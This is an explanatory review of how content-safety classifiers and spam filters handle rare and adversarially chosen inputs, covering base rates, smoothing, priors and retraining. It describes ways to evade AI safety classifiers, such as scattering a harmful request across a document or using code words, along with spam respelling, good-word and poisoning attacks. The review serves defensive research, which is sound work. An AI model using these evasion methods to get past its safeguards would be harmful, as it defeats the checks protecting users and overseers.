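# Robustness of content-safety classifiers to rare and adversarially chosen inputs

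## What a content-safety classifier does and why rare inputs are hard for it

A content-safety classifier is a model that scores text for harmfulness so that a system can allow, block or reroute it. Online platforms run these classifiers on their users' posts. AI companies run them on what people send to a chatbot and what it writes back, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is one current model deployed with them. The simplest classifiers count words, while the most elaborate are guard models, which are language models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further on one narrow task) to recognise harmful text. Guard models run separately from the model they protect.

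Content-safety classifiers learn from examples labeled harmful or harmless. They learn weights for features, which are anything in the input that affects the score, such as a word, a phrase, a format or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. A common feature may appear in thousands of training examples, but a rare one appears in few, so the classifier has little evidence for setting its weight. It has no evidence for a feature that never appears in training. Harmful text is scarce in ordinary traffic, so many of the features a content-safety classifier most needs are rare.

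### Where classifiers sit

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used both with Anthropic's Claude. Their output classifier computes a new score at every token (a word or a piece of a word), and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes a set limit.

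This arrangement has a gap because neither classifier sees the prompt and the answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways to exploit it. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking document, or get the model to answer in code words that look innocent to anyone who has not read the prompt. The researchers tried to close the gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as it is generated. Outside testers working for bounties found serious vulnerabilities 2.2 times less often per attempt in the new system than in the old one. That ratio rests on small counts, with 2 vulnerabilities found in the new system and 13 in the old. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

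### Scores, thresholds and error measures

A content-safety classifier turns text into a number. The raw score, or logit, is usually the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A logit of 0 means even odds, a logit of 3 means a probability of harm of about 95%, and a logit of −3 means about 5%. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and a threshold so low that the system flags everything makes the classifier useless.

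Suppose 170 out of a million prompts are harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports about this rate of threatening hate speech in a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The usual measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
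|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of traffic that is harmful | 0.017% (170 of 1,000,000) |
| False positive rate | share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags | 0.1% (about 1,000 of 999,830) |
| Miss rate | share of harmful inputs that it does not flag | 10% (17 of 170) |
| Recall | share of harmful inputs that it flags | 90% (153 of 170) |
| Flag rate | share of all traffic that it flags, harmful or not | 0.115% (about 1,150 of 1,000,000) |
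| Precision | share of flags that are correct | 13% (153 of about 1,150) |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | 99.9% |

So a classifier that sounds excellent is wrong in about seven of every eight flags it raises. Its accuracy doesn't reveal this, because a program that never flags anything would make only 170 mistakes in the million and reach 99.98%, higher than the classifier's accuracy. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human annotators. Simple agreement was high whatever the annotators did with the few harmful cases, so the audit scored them on a sample rich in harmful and suspicious texts.

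Precision follows from the other measures by Bayes' theorem. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 13% to 14.5%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 60%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed the same effect for programs that search computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected that people would stop looking at the alarms.

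Test sets usually hide the problem because they contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 invented messages about fraud, bullying and similar harms. Precision on the English messages ranged from 96% to 100% across categories. When precision was recalculated for traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful, its guaranteed minimum fell to between 8% and 20%.

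Those minimums are deliberately pessimistic because they combine the worst plausible recall with the worst plausible false positive rate. In three of the six categories, the service flagged no harmless English messages. But each category had only a little over a hundred such messages, and zero flags in a sample that small is still compatible with a false positive rate of 3.2%. A tester would need nearly 4,000 harmless messages with no flags to rule out a rate above 0.1% by the same statistical method.

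Low base rates can also change which classifier is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, where base rates affect precision in the same way. A combination of several detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of one single detector. At a base rate of 1%, the combination's precision was 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector. For text, *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a language model reason before it gives a safety verdict raised overall accuracy but lowered recall at the very low false positive rates that deployment requires, often below 1%, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the worse classifier for deployment.

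A false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts the classifier is tested on. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports an example with activation probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the protected model. With its threshold set on harmless prompts full of alarming words, a simple probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safeguards). The protected model refused only 4% of those prompts. Anyone quoting a false positive rate should therefore say what traffic it was measured on.

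Miss rates need a similar correction to measure danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the failure rate in each category of harm by how often that category occurs in real conversations. A 1% failure rate in a common category exposes far more people to harm than the same rate in a rare one. This weighting leaves out how severe each miss is, which is the main worry for chemical or biological weapons.

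### Three causes of error on a rare input

A classifier can misclassify a rare input because it was trained on too few similar examples (variance), because those examples were unrepresentative (bias), or because it lacks the knowledge or context needed to classify the input (capability).

Variance is error due to chance in the training sample, and it is larger when the sample is small. If a phrase is harmful in half of its uses and occurs in three training examples, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three are harmful. A classifier that relies on raw frequency would then treat the phrase as always harmful. With 300 examples, the harmful share would nearly always be between 44% and 56%.

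Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, show how much chance affects the verdicts of ordinary moderation models. They trained the same classifier of toxic text 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. Roughly 30% of test texts got conflicting verdicts from at least two versions, including some texts on which human annotators all agreed. This is a strict measure, since one dissenting version is enough, and most of the test sets were built to be difficult. The experiment did not vary the training sample, but the conflicts show that the training data alone did not determine the verdict on those texts.

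In this three-way split, bias is a fault in the data that more data of the same kind will not fix. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic. The public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while real prompts were much longer and frequently contained worked examples for the model to imitate. Test data can be unrepresentative too. In Tuzhykov's study, recall was 94% on harmful messages written by Claude, one of the two models that supplied nearly all the test cases, but 68% on those written by Qwen, a model held out as a check. With only 28 harmful Qwen messages, the size of the gap is uncertain, but Tuzhykov treats the gap as a warning that the headline recall may be too high.

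Some failures come from limits in a classifier's capability that more training examples cannot fix. For example, an output classifier that sees an answer in code words, without the prompt that set up the code, lacks the information it needs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of this kind for prompt filters using time-lock puzzles, cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make and slow to solve. If such puzzles exist, there are language models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. The paper acknowledges that the model in its proof behaves in a contrived way, and the theorem does not show that today's filters fail for this reason. It does rule out a general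 guarantee for filters that run much faster than the models they protect, however well the filters are trained.

An older piece of statistics explains why the causes call for different remedies. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a classifier's errors, false positives and misses included, into three parts. Variance is what changes from one training sample to the next. What they call bias is the misfit of a model too simple for its task, a different thing from unrepresentative data, which they set aside. Noise is the error that would remain even for the best possible classifier with the same information. They model the error after *n* training examples as

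error(*n*) = *α* × *n*^(−*β*) + *δ*

where *α*, *β* and *δ* are constants that one fits to the data. More examples shrink the first term. The remainder *δ* stays, and the part of it that is noise yields only to new kinds of information, such as the prompt that an output classifier never saw.

Smoothing addresses the first term. In its simplest form, it adds a few imaginary examples to the real ones. If three out of three real uses are harmful, adding one harmful and one harmless example makes it four out of five, which lowers the estimate from 100% to 80%. The same addition barely changes an estimate based on 300 examples. For the other causes, smoothing can at best make a wrong score less extreme, because it doesn't supply missing context or correct a skewed sample.

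The causes are hard for an outside tester to tell apart. The service Tuzhykov tested caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of reports from bystanders about harm in progress. Its training data may have contained too few bystander reports, or the wrong kind. The test also left out a setting the service offers for such reports, so missing context may explain part of the gap.

### Rare by chance and rare by choice

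Some inputs are rare because few people happen to write them, and others because someone searched for text that was new to the classifier. An average error rate describes the first kind well enough. A miss rate of 10% means that about ten of every 100 harmful prompts drawn from ordinary traffic get through. But it is a poor guide to how many get through when someone finds one prompt that works and sends it 100 times, because the average weights each input by how often it occurs in ordinary traffic, while an attacker chooses which inputs to send.

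Inputs that are rare by chance still cause failures at scale. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 requests, but is almost certain to appear in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that such failures are partly predictable. For each test query, they estimated the probability that a language model would give a particular harmful answer, then extrapolated from the largest of these probabilities, which account for most of the risk. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They studied the answers of language models rather than the decisions of classifiers, and their method assumes that attackers do not adapt. If an attacker learns from each refusal, later queries no longer come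 from the distribution that the forecaster sampled.

When attackers choose rare inputs deliberately, the worst input matters more than the average one. Sharma and colleagues therefore aim their defence at the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on the great majority of questions in a field. In the last test that Cunningham and colleagues report, about 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. Even at that low rate the vulnerability matters, because an attack counted as serious only if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and anyone who has such an attack can reuse it until someone fixes the vulnerability. The time it took to find, 30 hours in this case, is more useful to a defender than the average rate.

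### Four techniques called smoothing

Four techniques are called smoothing, but only count smoothing directly addresses a shortage of examples. It moves a frequency estimated from few examples towards a prior value, the value one would have assumed without them. Label smoothing trains a classifier towards targets such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, which discourages extreme scores. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority verdict. Logit smoothing, which Cunningham and colleagues use in their activation probes, averages the raw score over neighbouring tokens before comparing it with the threshold, so a single token with an unusually high score is less likely to cause a harmless answer to be blocked.

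## Spam filters: smoothing for rare words, and senders who adapted (2002 to 2017)

Email filters of the early 2000s are the clearest example of count smoothing because they scored each message word by word, using counts that anyone could check by hand. They also faced adversaries early, as people who sent spam (unsolicited bulk email) changed their wording once filters began to block it. Researchers therefore had to handle both words that happened to be rare in the training mail and words that senders chose because filters had little or no data on them.

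*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a filter trained on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 wanted messages. It missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no wanted mail. Graham measured this on his own mail, with a filter that had learned his vocabulary, and he recommended that every user train their own filter the same way.

### How a naive Bayes filter adds up words

A naive Bayes filter treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. For each word *w* it needs two rates, the share of spam messages that contain the word and the share of wanted messages that do. The score of a message is then

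log-odds of spam = ln(P(spam) / P(wanted)) + Σ ln(P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | wanted))

where the sum runs over the words in the message. The first term reflects the base rate. A word that is five times as common in spam as in wanted mail adds ln 5, or 1.61. A word that is equally common in both adds nothing, and a word more typical of wanted mail subtracts. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class. That is false for real email, so the filter counts overlapping evidence more than once, but the assumption reduces training to counting.

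A word that occurs in only one class of the training mail gets an infinite weight. Suppose "replica" occurs in two of 1,000 spam messages and in none of 1,000 wanted ones. Its weight is ln(0.002 / 0), or plus infinity, so a single mention blocks a message whatever else it contains, even though two training examples are too little evidence for that. A word seen only in wanted mail has a weight of minus infinity and would get any spam through. If a message contains one word of each kind, its score is undefined.

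Graham dealt with the problem using settings he found by trial and error. He capped each word's spam probability at 0.99 and kept it above 0.01, skipped words with fewer than about five occurrences, and doubled the counts from wanted mail to reduce false positives. These settings work, but the cap gives the same score to a word seen six times as to one seen 600 times, if both appeared only in spam.

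### Laplace smoothing and Robinson's formula

A prior replaces the caps with a calculation. Let *θ* be the true share of spam among all messages that contain a certain word. Before seeing any examples, one can express a belief about *θ* as a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

*θ*^(*u* − 1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*v* − 1)

The constants *u* and *v* set where the belief is centred and how firm it is. Now suppose that *q* of the *n* training messages with the word are spam. The probability of that result is proportional to *θ*^*q* × (1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *q*). Bayes' theorem says to multiply the two expressions, which gives

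*θ*^(*u* + *q* − 1) × (1 − *θ*)^(*v* + *n* − *q* − 1)

This is another beta distribution, and its mean is

estimate = (*u* + *q*) / (*u* + *v* + *n*)

Count smoothing therefore adds *u* imaginary spam messages and *v* imaginary wanted messages. Setting both to 1 makes every value of *θ* equally likely before any messages are counted, and gives Laplace smoothing, (*q* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, rewrote the same estimate in terms that are easier to tune. He used *x* for the spam probability one would assume for a word without any data, *s* for the strength of that assumption in messages, and *p* for the word's observed spam share. Substituting *s* = *u* + *v*, *s*·*x* = *u* and *n*·*p* = *q* gives his formula:

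*f* = (*s*·*x* + *n*·*p*) / (*s* + *n*)

Robinson suggested starting with *s* = 1 and *x* = 0.5 and adjusting both by testing. With those starting values, a word seen twice, both times in spam, scores (0.5 + 2) / 3 = 0.83, which is a log-odds of 1.61. The table shows how a word's score grows as it appears in more messages, all of them spam.

| Messages with the word, all spam | Unsmoothed share | Laplace smoothing (log-odds) | Robinson, *s* = 1, *x* = 0.5 (log-odds) |
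|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 (0.69) | 0.75 (1.10) |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 (1.10) | 0.83 (1.61) |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 (2.40) | 0.95 (3.04) |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 (4.62) | 0.995 (5.30) |

Robinson computed *p* by dividing the word's rate in spam by the sum of its rates in spam and in wanted mail, rather than from raw counts. The result is the share of messages containing the word that would be spam if half of all mail were spam. The log-odds of this *p* equals the weight that naive Bayes gives the word, so the formula smooths naive Bayes weights directly. Robinson deliberately left out the base rate of spam, so an operator who wants a true probability has to add it back separately. He reports that replacing *p* with *f* made classification more reliable in every test, but he gives no error rates.

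He also changed how the filter combined the evidence from individual words. His method, adapted from the statistician R. A. Fisher, measures the evidence for spam and the evidence for wanted mail separately, then compares them. Messages with strong evidence on both sides, such as spam forwarded to a friend with comments, score near 0.5, as do messages with no strong evidence either way. SpamBayes, an open-source filter that used his approach, marked such messages as uncertain so that the recipient could check them more carefully.

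The prior also matters for rare words in a much larger filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes on about half a million messages labeled by Hotmail users. They dropped every feature with fewer than ten occurrences, which left nearly 290,000. Many of the weights still bunched at a few values, because many features had appeared a few times in one class and never in the other. The prior determined where those bunches lay. The prior that worked best on ordinary mail was weak, with only 0.1 of an imaginary message per class. If the two classes are equally large, a word seen in ten spam messages and no wanted ones then weighs ln(10.1 / 0.1), or 4.6. With one whole imaginary message per class, it would weigh 2.4.

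### How many words will be new

To choose a prior for unseen words, a designer needs to know how often they will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which carries the names of the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, answers this from the training text alone:

share of future words that are new ≈ (words seen exactly once) / (all words seen, counting repeats)

If a million running words of training mail include 25,000 words that occur only once, about 2.5% of the running words in the next batch should be new. This estimate comes from removing one running word from the training mail at random and treating it as the next word to arrive. The removed word is missing from the remaining mail only if it occurred once, which happens 2.5% of the time.

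Taking the same count for each class gives a value for *x*, which depends on the mail. Suppose the training set holds equal amounts of spam and wanted mail, and the once-only words make up 3.5% of the running words in spam and 1.5% of those in wanted mail. A new word is then 2.33 times as likely to come from spam, so *x* = 0.7. Graham settled on 0.4 for words his filter had never seen, reasoning that the words in spam are usually familiar ones.

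Good–Turing estimation assumes that new messages come from the same source as the training text. It can reasonably estimate how many new surnames and product names will appear in next week's mail, but not how many new spellings a sender will invent after reading about the filter.

### Priors on the weights of logistic regression

Naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's counts alone. Logistic regression scores a message with the same kind of weighted sum but fits all the weights together, choosing the values that make the training labels most probable. This reduces double counting, because two words that always appear together can split the weight that one of them would get alone. Text datasets often have more features than documents. Madigan, in *High Dimensional Bayesian Classifiers*, points out that fitting without a prior tends to overfit, and that it has no defined solution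 in that case.

The remedy is again a prior, this time on the weights. In practice a prior is a penalty that the fitting procedure adds to the training error:

Gaussian prior: training error + Σ *w*² / (2*σ*²)

Laplace prior: training error + *λ* × Σ |*w*|

A Gaussian prior penalizes large weights heavily and small ones hardly at all, so it shrinks weights without bringing them to zero. A Laplace prior adds the same penalty for every unit of weight, so a word's weight stays at zero unless a small move away from zero improves the fit by more than the added penalty.

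The difference matters most for rare words. If a word occurs in two spam messages and no wanted mail, and nothing else in those messages is informative, the Gaussian prior with *σ*² = 1 gives it a weight of 0.67. The Laplace prior with *λ* = 1 gives it a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from the classifier. If the word occurs in 200 spam messages instead, the Gaussian prior gives it a weight of 3.9 and the Laplace prior gives it 5.3.

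Genkin, Lewis and Madigan, in *Large-Scale Bayesian Logistic Regression for Text Categorization*, found that the Laplace prior avoided overfitting and produced sparse models, in which most weights are zero. These models were at least as effective as logistic regression with a Gaussian prior, or a support vector machine (another way of fitting a weighted sum), after a separate step had reduced the number of features. *MAP Estimates with Laplace Priors* also describes the Laplace prior as more accurate than the Gaussian one in several language experiments, under cross-validation. Cross-validation trains on one part of a collection and tests on another, so it measures how well a filter handles words that are rare by chance, but not how well it handles messages rewritten by someone who has studied the filter.

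### One message, respelled

In an invented example, a filter scores the spam message "Cheap replica watches, reply today". Half of the filter's training mail is spam, so the base-rate term is zero. The filter adds up Robinson's smoothed scores with *s* = 1 and *x* = 0.5, and blocks a message when the probability of spam is above 0.9 (a log-odds of 2.20), the threshold Graham used.

| Word | Spam share in training | Smoothed score | Log-odds |
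|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 36 of 40 messages | 0.89 | +2.09 |
| replica | 2 of 2 | 0.83 | +1.61 |
| watches | 14 of 20 | 0.69 | +0.80 |
| reply | 100 of 200 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| today | 45 of 150 | 0.30 | −0.84 |
| Whole message | | 0.97 | +3.66 |

The filter blocks the message, so the sender changes "cheap" to "che@p". A person reads the same word, but "che@p" is not in the filter's training data, so it gets the neutral prior of 0.5 and adds nothing to the total. The total falls by 2.09 to 1.57, a spam probability of 0.83, and the message gets through. Smoothing has worked as intended, since the filter has no evidence about "che@p", but the new spelling also prevents the filter from using its evidence about "cheap".

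The obvious fix is to treat unseen words as suspicious. If each scores 0.7, it adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, to the message's total. The respelled message rises to 2.42, and the filter blocks it again. The sender can then respell "replica" as well, which lowers the total to 1.66, below the threshold. Respelling still lowers the total whenever the original word added more than 0.85.

Every new name and foreign word in wanted mail also adds 0.85 to the spam score. A message might introduce four people whose names the filter has never seen, while its other words add up to −1, a spam probability of 27%. The four names add 3.39, which raises the probability to 92%, so the filter blocks the message. These errors mainly affect people who write to strangers, or who use names and languages that were scarce in the training mail.

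Graham instead expected filters to learn respelled words automatically, and to treat them as stronger evidence of spam than the originals because wanted mail never contains them. After four labeled copies, Robinson's formula does give "che@p" a weight of 2.20, slightly more than "cheap" has. But this protection begins only after someone has received those copies and marked them as spam, and the next spelling starts again from zero.

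### Spam filtering as a game

Graham had asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues turned that question into a game between a classifier and an adversary. In their spam experiments, the sender earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change to it. The sender knows the filter completely and looks for the set of changes that brings the message below the threshold while losing the fewest points. If those changes would lose more than 20 points, the sender leaves the message unchanged.

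They ran the game on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 wanted ones from a linguistics mailing list. In one version the sender could add about 20 words, in another about 200 characters' worth of words, and in a third replace about 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. The defence was a second classifier that anticipated these changes. For each incoming message, it added up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an optimal sender would have turned into that message, and used the total in place of the usual probability of seeing that message among spam.

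| What the sender does | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words, at a cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

These figures are for a setting in which blocking a wanted message is penalized ten times as heavily as letting a spam message through. The ordinary filter blocked 2 wanted messages. The adversary-aware filter blocked none when the sender added words and 1 when the sender used synonyms. With the penalty for blocking wanted mail raised to 1,000, the adversary-aware filter blocked no wanted messages, but it missed 164 of the 481 spam messages when the sender added words and 229 when the sender used synonyms.

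The blank cell in the table matters because the adversary-aware classifier assumes that a sender who could profitably disguise a message will always do so. If an obvious spam message arrives undisguised when a disguise would have been profitable, the paper's formula gives it zero probability of being spam. Spammers who don't bother with disguises would therefore get through, and the experiments did not include any. Real mail comes from both careful and lazy senders, so an operator would have to combine this classifier with an ordinary one, which might raise the low false positive count.

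Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with the sender adding words. The classifier's performance kept swinging between two levels. After spammers added certain words, the filter stopped rating those words as innocent, so spammers dropped them. The next filter learned from mail without those words and rated them as innocent again. The paper leaves open what an optimal strategy over many rounds would be, and what happens when each side has to guess what the other knows.

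### Words typical of wanted mail

Lowd and Meek thought that an attacker with complete knowledge and an optimal strategy was unrealistic, and in 2005 they measured what a less informed sender could achieve. They studied one kind of attack, in which the sender adds "good words", words typical of wanted mail, to otherwise unchanged spam. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 10,000 later messages, with each filter's threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of wanted mail. That rate is very high for email, and they attribute some of it to users who had mislabeled their messages. They mention that the filters were even easier to evade at 5%.

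Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because so many spammers were already doing it that an average dictionary word had become slight evidence of spam. Common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get the median blocked message through. Senders did far better with words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam, which anyone can find by counting words in public collections. They did better still when they could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked.

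| What the sender has | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Public word counts only | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| More than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. However, it was easier to evade for a sender who could test it, because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding words with a total weight of −1 gets the median blocked message through. The strongest good word had a weight of −0.63 in logistic regression and −0.13 in naive Bayes.

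A tighter prior helped somewhat. When Lowd and Meek cut the variance of the Gaussian prior from 0.1 to 0.01, the sender needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many test messages. The filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. They expected an even tighter prior to make the filter more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail. They left respelled words and a fuller study of how priors affect the weights to later work.

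The experiment did not test Graham's main defence, which was to train a separate filter on each person's mail. Hotmail users had each labeled too few messages for that, so Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody, and a good word found once worked against every mailbox. Graham had argued that personal filters would prevent this because a sender cannot know which words are typical of a particular person's mail. In his own mail, the name of a programming language he often wrote about, "Lisp", was almost enough to get a message through the filter.

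Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports a related proposal, which smooths each word's score according to how easily a sender could guess the word. The scores of common words would move towards 0.5 even when the filter has plenty of data about them, because a sender can safely assume that they appear in the recipient's wanted mail. Count smoothing mainly changes the scores of rare words and leaves those of common words almost untouched.

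### Evenly spread weights against sparse ones

If a filter is easy to evade because a few words have most of the weight, one answer is to spread the weight over more words. Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned against giving any single feature too much weight, especially when features change over time or may go missing. They used game theory to train classifiers that avoid this. Kolcz and Teo (2009) brought the idea of adjusting feature weights for robustness to a conference on email and spam with their paper *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*.

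Spreading a filter's weight across more words can force a sender to remove more of them. Suppose a spam message scores 6 and the filter blocks anything that scores 2 or more. In one filter, two words carry a weight of 3 each, so the sender has to remove both. In another, twelve words carry 0.5 each, so the sender has to remove nine. Both filters give the original message the same score, so a test on ordinary mail might not distinguish them.

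The Laplace prior favors a sparse filter, which gives many words a weight of zero. If "cheap" and "inexpensive" usually appear in the same spam messages, the filter can keep the weight for "cheap" and set the weight for "inexpensive" to zero with little loss of accuracy. This reduces overfitting because fewer weights can fit chance patterns in the training data. However, it also lets a sender replace "cheap" with "inexpensive", which the filter ignores.

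Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, deal with the same problem at an earlier stage, when a designer decides which words the filter will use at all. The usual methods keep the set of words that gives the best accuracy. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the set that maximises

*G* + *λ* × *S*

where *G* is the expected performance on unaltered mail and *S* is the average number of changes a sender must make to get a malicious message through. The constant *λ* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for security. They knew of no way to estimate *S* without simulating attacks on the classifier, so the method has to train and attack a new classifier for each candidate set of words.

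*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) gave a mathematical basis to the case for even weights, which until then had rested mostly on intuition. If a sender can change *k* words, the score can fall by at most *k* times the largest weight in the filter. The best defence against such a sender is therefore a penalty on the largest weight alone (the infinity norm), which tends to make all weights equal in size. An attacker who makes small changes to every feature at once, such as the pixels of an image, calls for a different penalty, the sum of squared weights that a Gaussian prior supplies. The argument builds on an earlier theorem that training against worst-case changes of limited size amounts to training with a penalty on the weights.

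They tested this on the TREC 2007 collection of about 75,000 emails, repeatedly drawing 1,000 messages, half for training and half for testing. The simulated sender knew the filter perfectly and could add or remove words. As the number of changed words grew, the filter with the infinity-norm penalty lost performance most slowly. A filter that combined the infinity-norm and Laplace penalties was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights.

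More even weights do not always make a classifier more secure, however. Demontis and colleagues also tested detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but cannot remove them without breaking the file. There the compromise was more secure than a standard support vector machine, even though its weights were less even. Their measure of evenness does not account for the restriction on removals because it treats additions and removals alike.

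The experiment also does not show how even weights affect rare words, because the spam filters used only the 200 most informative words from the first 5,000 emails. This leaves out most of the words whose weights rest on little evidence. With a full vocabulary, the designer's aims of treating rare words cautiously and resisting evasion would conflict. Count smoothing gives a word less weight when there is less evidence for it. An infinity-norm penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the weight of a word seen twice can rise to that level without increasing the penalty. A filter trained with this penalty may be harder to evade but also more likely to block a wanted message because of a coincidence in its training data.

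### Retraining on messages that got through

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found against good words was to retrain the filter on spam that contained them. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages and duplicated the set in the training data to give it more weight. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%, depending on the filter and the attack. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack, whether or not the spam contained the added words.

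Lowd and Meek retrained each filter once and then tested it against the same list of words, without letting the sender search for a new list. They say they assume, and hope, that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) let the attacker respond to each new classifier. Their procedure trains a classifier, computes how an attacker would alter each malicious example to evade it, adds the altered examples to the training data, and repeats until no new ones appear, which took 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments. Because it keeps the altered examples from every earlier round, it is less likely to cycle the way Dalvi and colleagues' game did, in which each new model was trained only on the latest batch of mail.

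When the loop ends, the training data contain the attacker's best reply to the final classifier for every malicious example, along with all the earlier replies. The total training error is therefore at least as large as the error from the best replies alone, so minimising it minimises an upper bound on the damage. The guarantee covers only the training examples, and it fails if real attackers find better evasions than the simulated attacker does, or if the operator later removes or reweights the added examples to restore the balance between malicious and harmless mail.

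On the Enron email collection, with 30 word features, retraining did nearly as well as a much slower method that optimises directly against the attacker, and far better under attack than a standard support vector machine. Li and colleagues saw no significant loss on unaltered messages, even though retraining adds only malicious examples. They compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so their results do not show how much wanted mail the retrained filter would block. The experiment also used too few words to show much about rare ones.

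Regular retraining has its own risk, because senders supply part of the training data. An attacker can fill spam with ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks wanted mail. In two tests that Virus Bulletin describes, training on spam with added common words cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. In experiments with SpamBayes, Nelson found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. An attacker who knew enough about a particular email could keep it out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

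## Neural text classifiers: label smoothing, randomised smoothing and certificates (from 2017)

A word-counting filter stores one weight per word, so its operator can look up how many messages the weight for "replica" is based on. A neural text classifier turns each word into a vector of numbers and combines the vectors through many layers, so a word's effect depends on the words around it and no single weight records it. Most classifiers in this section are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or of closely related models. They all use the transformer, a network design from 2017.

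Neural text classifiers have no table of counts, so designers cannot apply count smoothing to them directly. Designers have instead smoothed the labels that the classifier trains on (label smoothing) or its predictions (randomised smoothing). Nearly all the experiments used film reviews, news stories or sentence pairs, so their error rates do not directly apply to harmful text.

### Why neural classifiers memorise rare examples

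Neural classifiers often fit 95% to 100% of their training examples, mislabeled ones included, while getting only 50% to 80% of new examples right. The usual remedy for such overfitting is regularisation, which means restraining the model during training, for instance with the priors on weights that spam filters used. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some memorisation is necessary for the best accuracy. He defines the memorisation of a training example as

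P(correct label on the example | training included it) − P(correct label on the example | training left it out)

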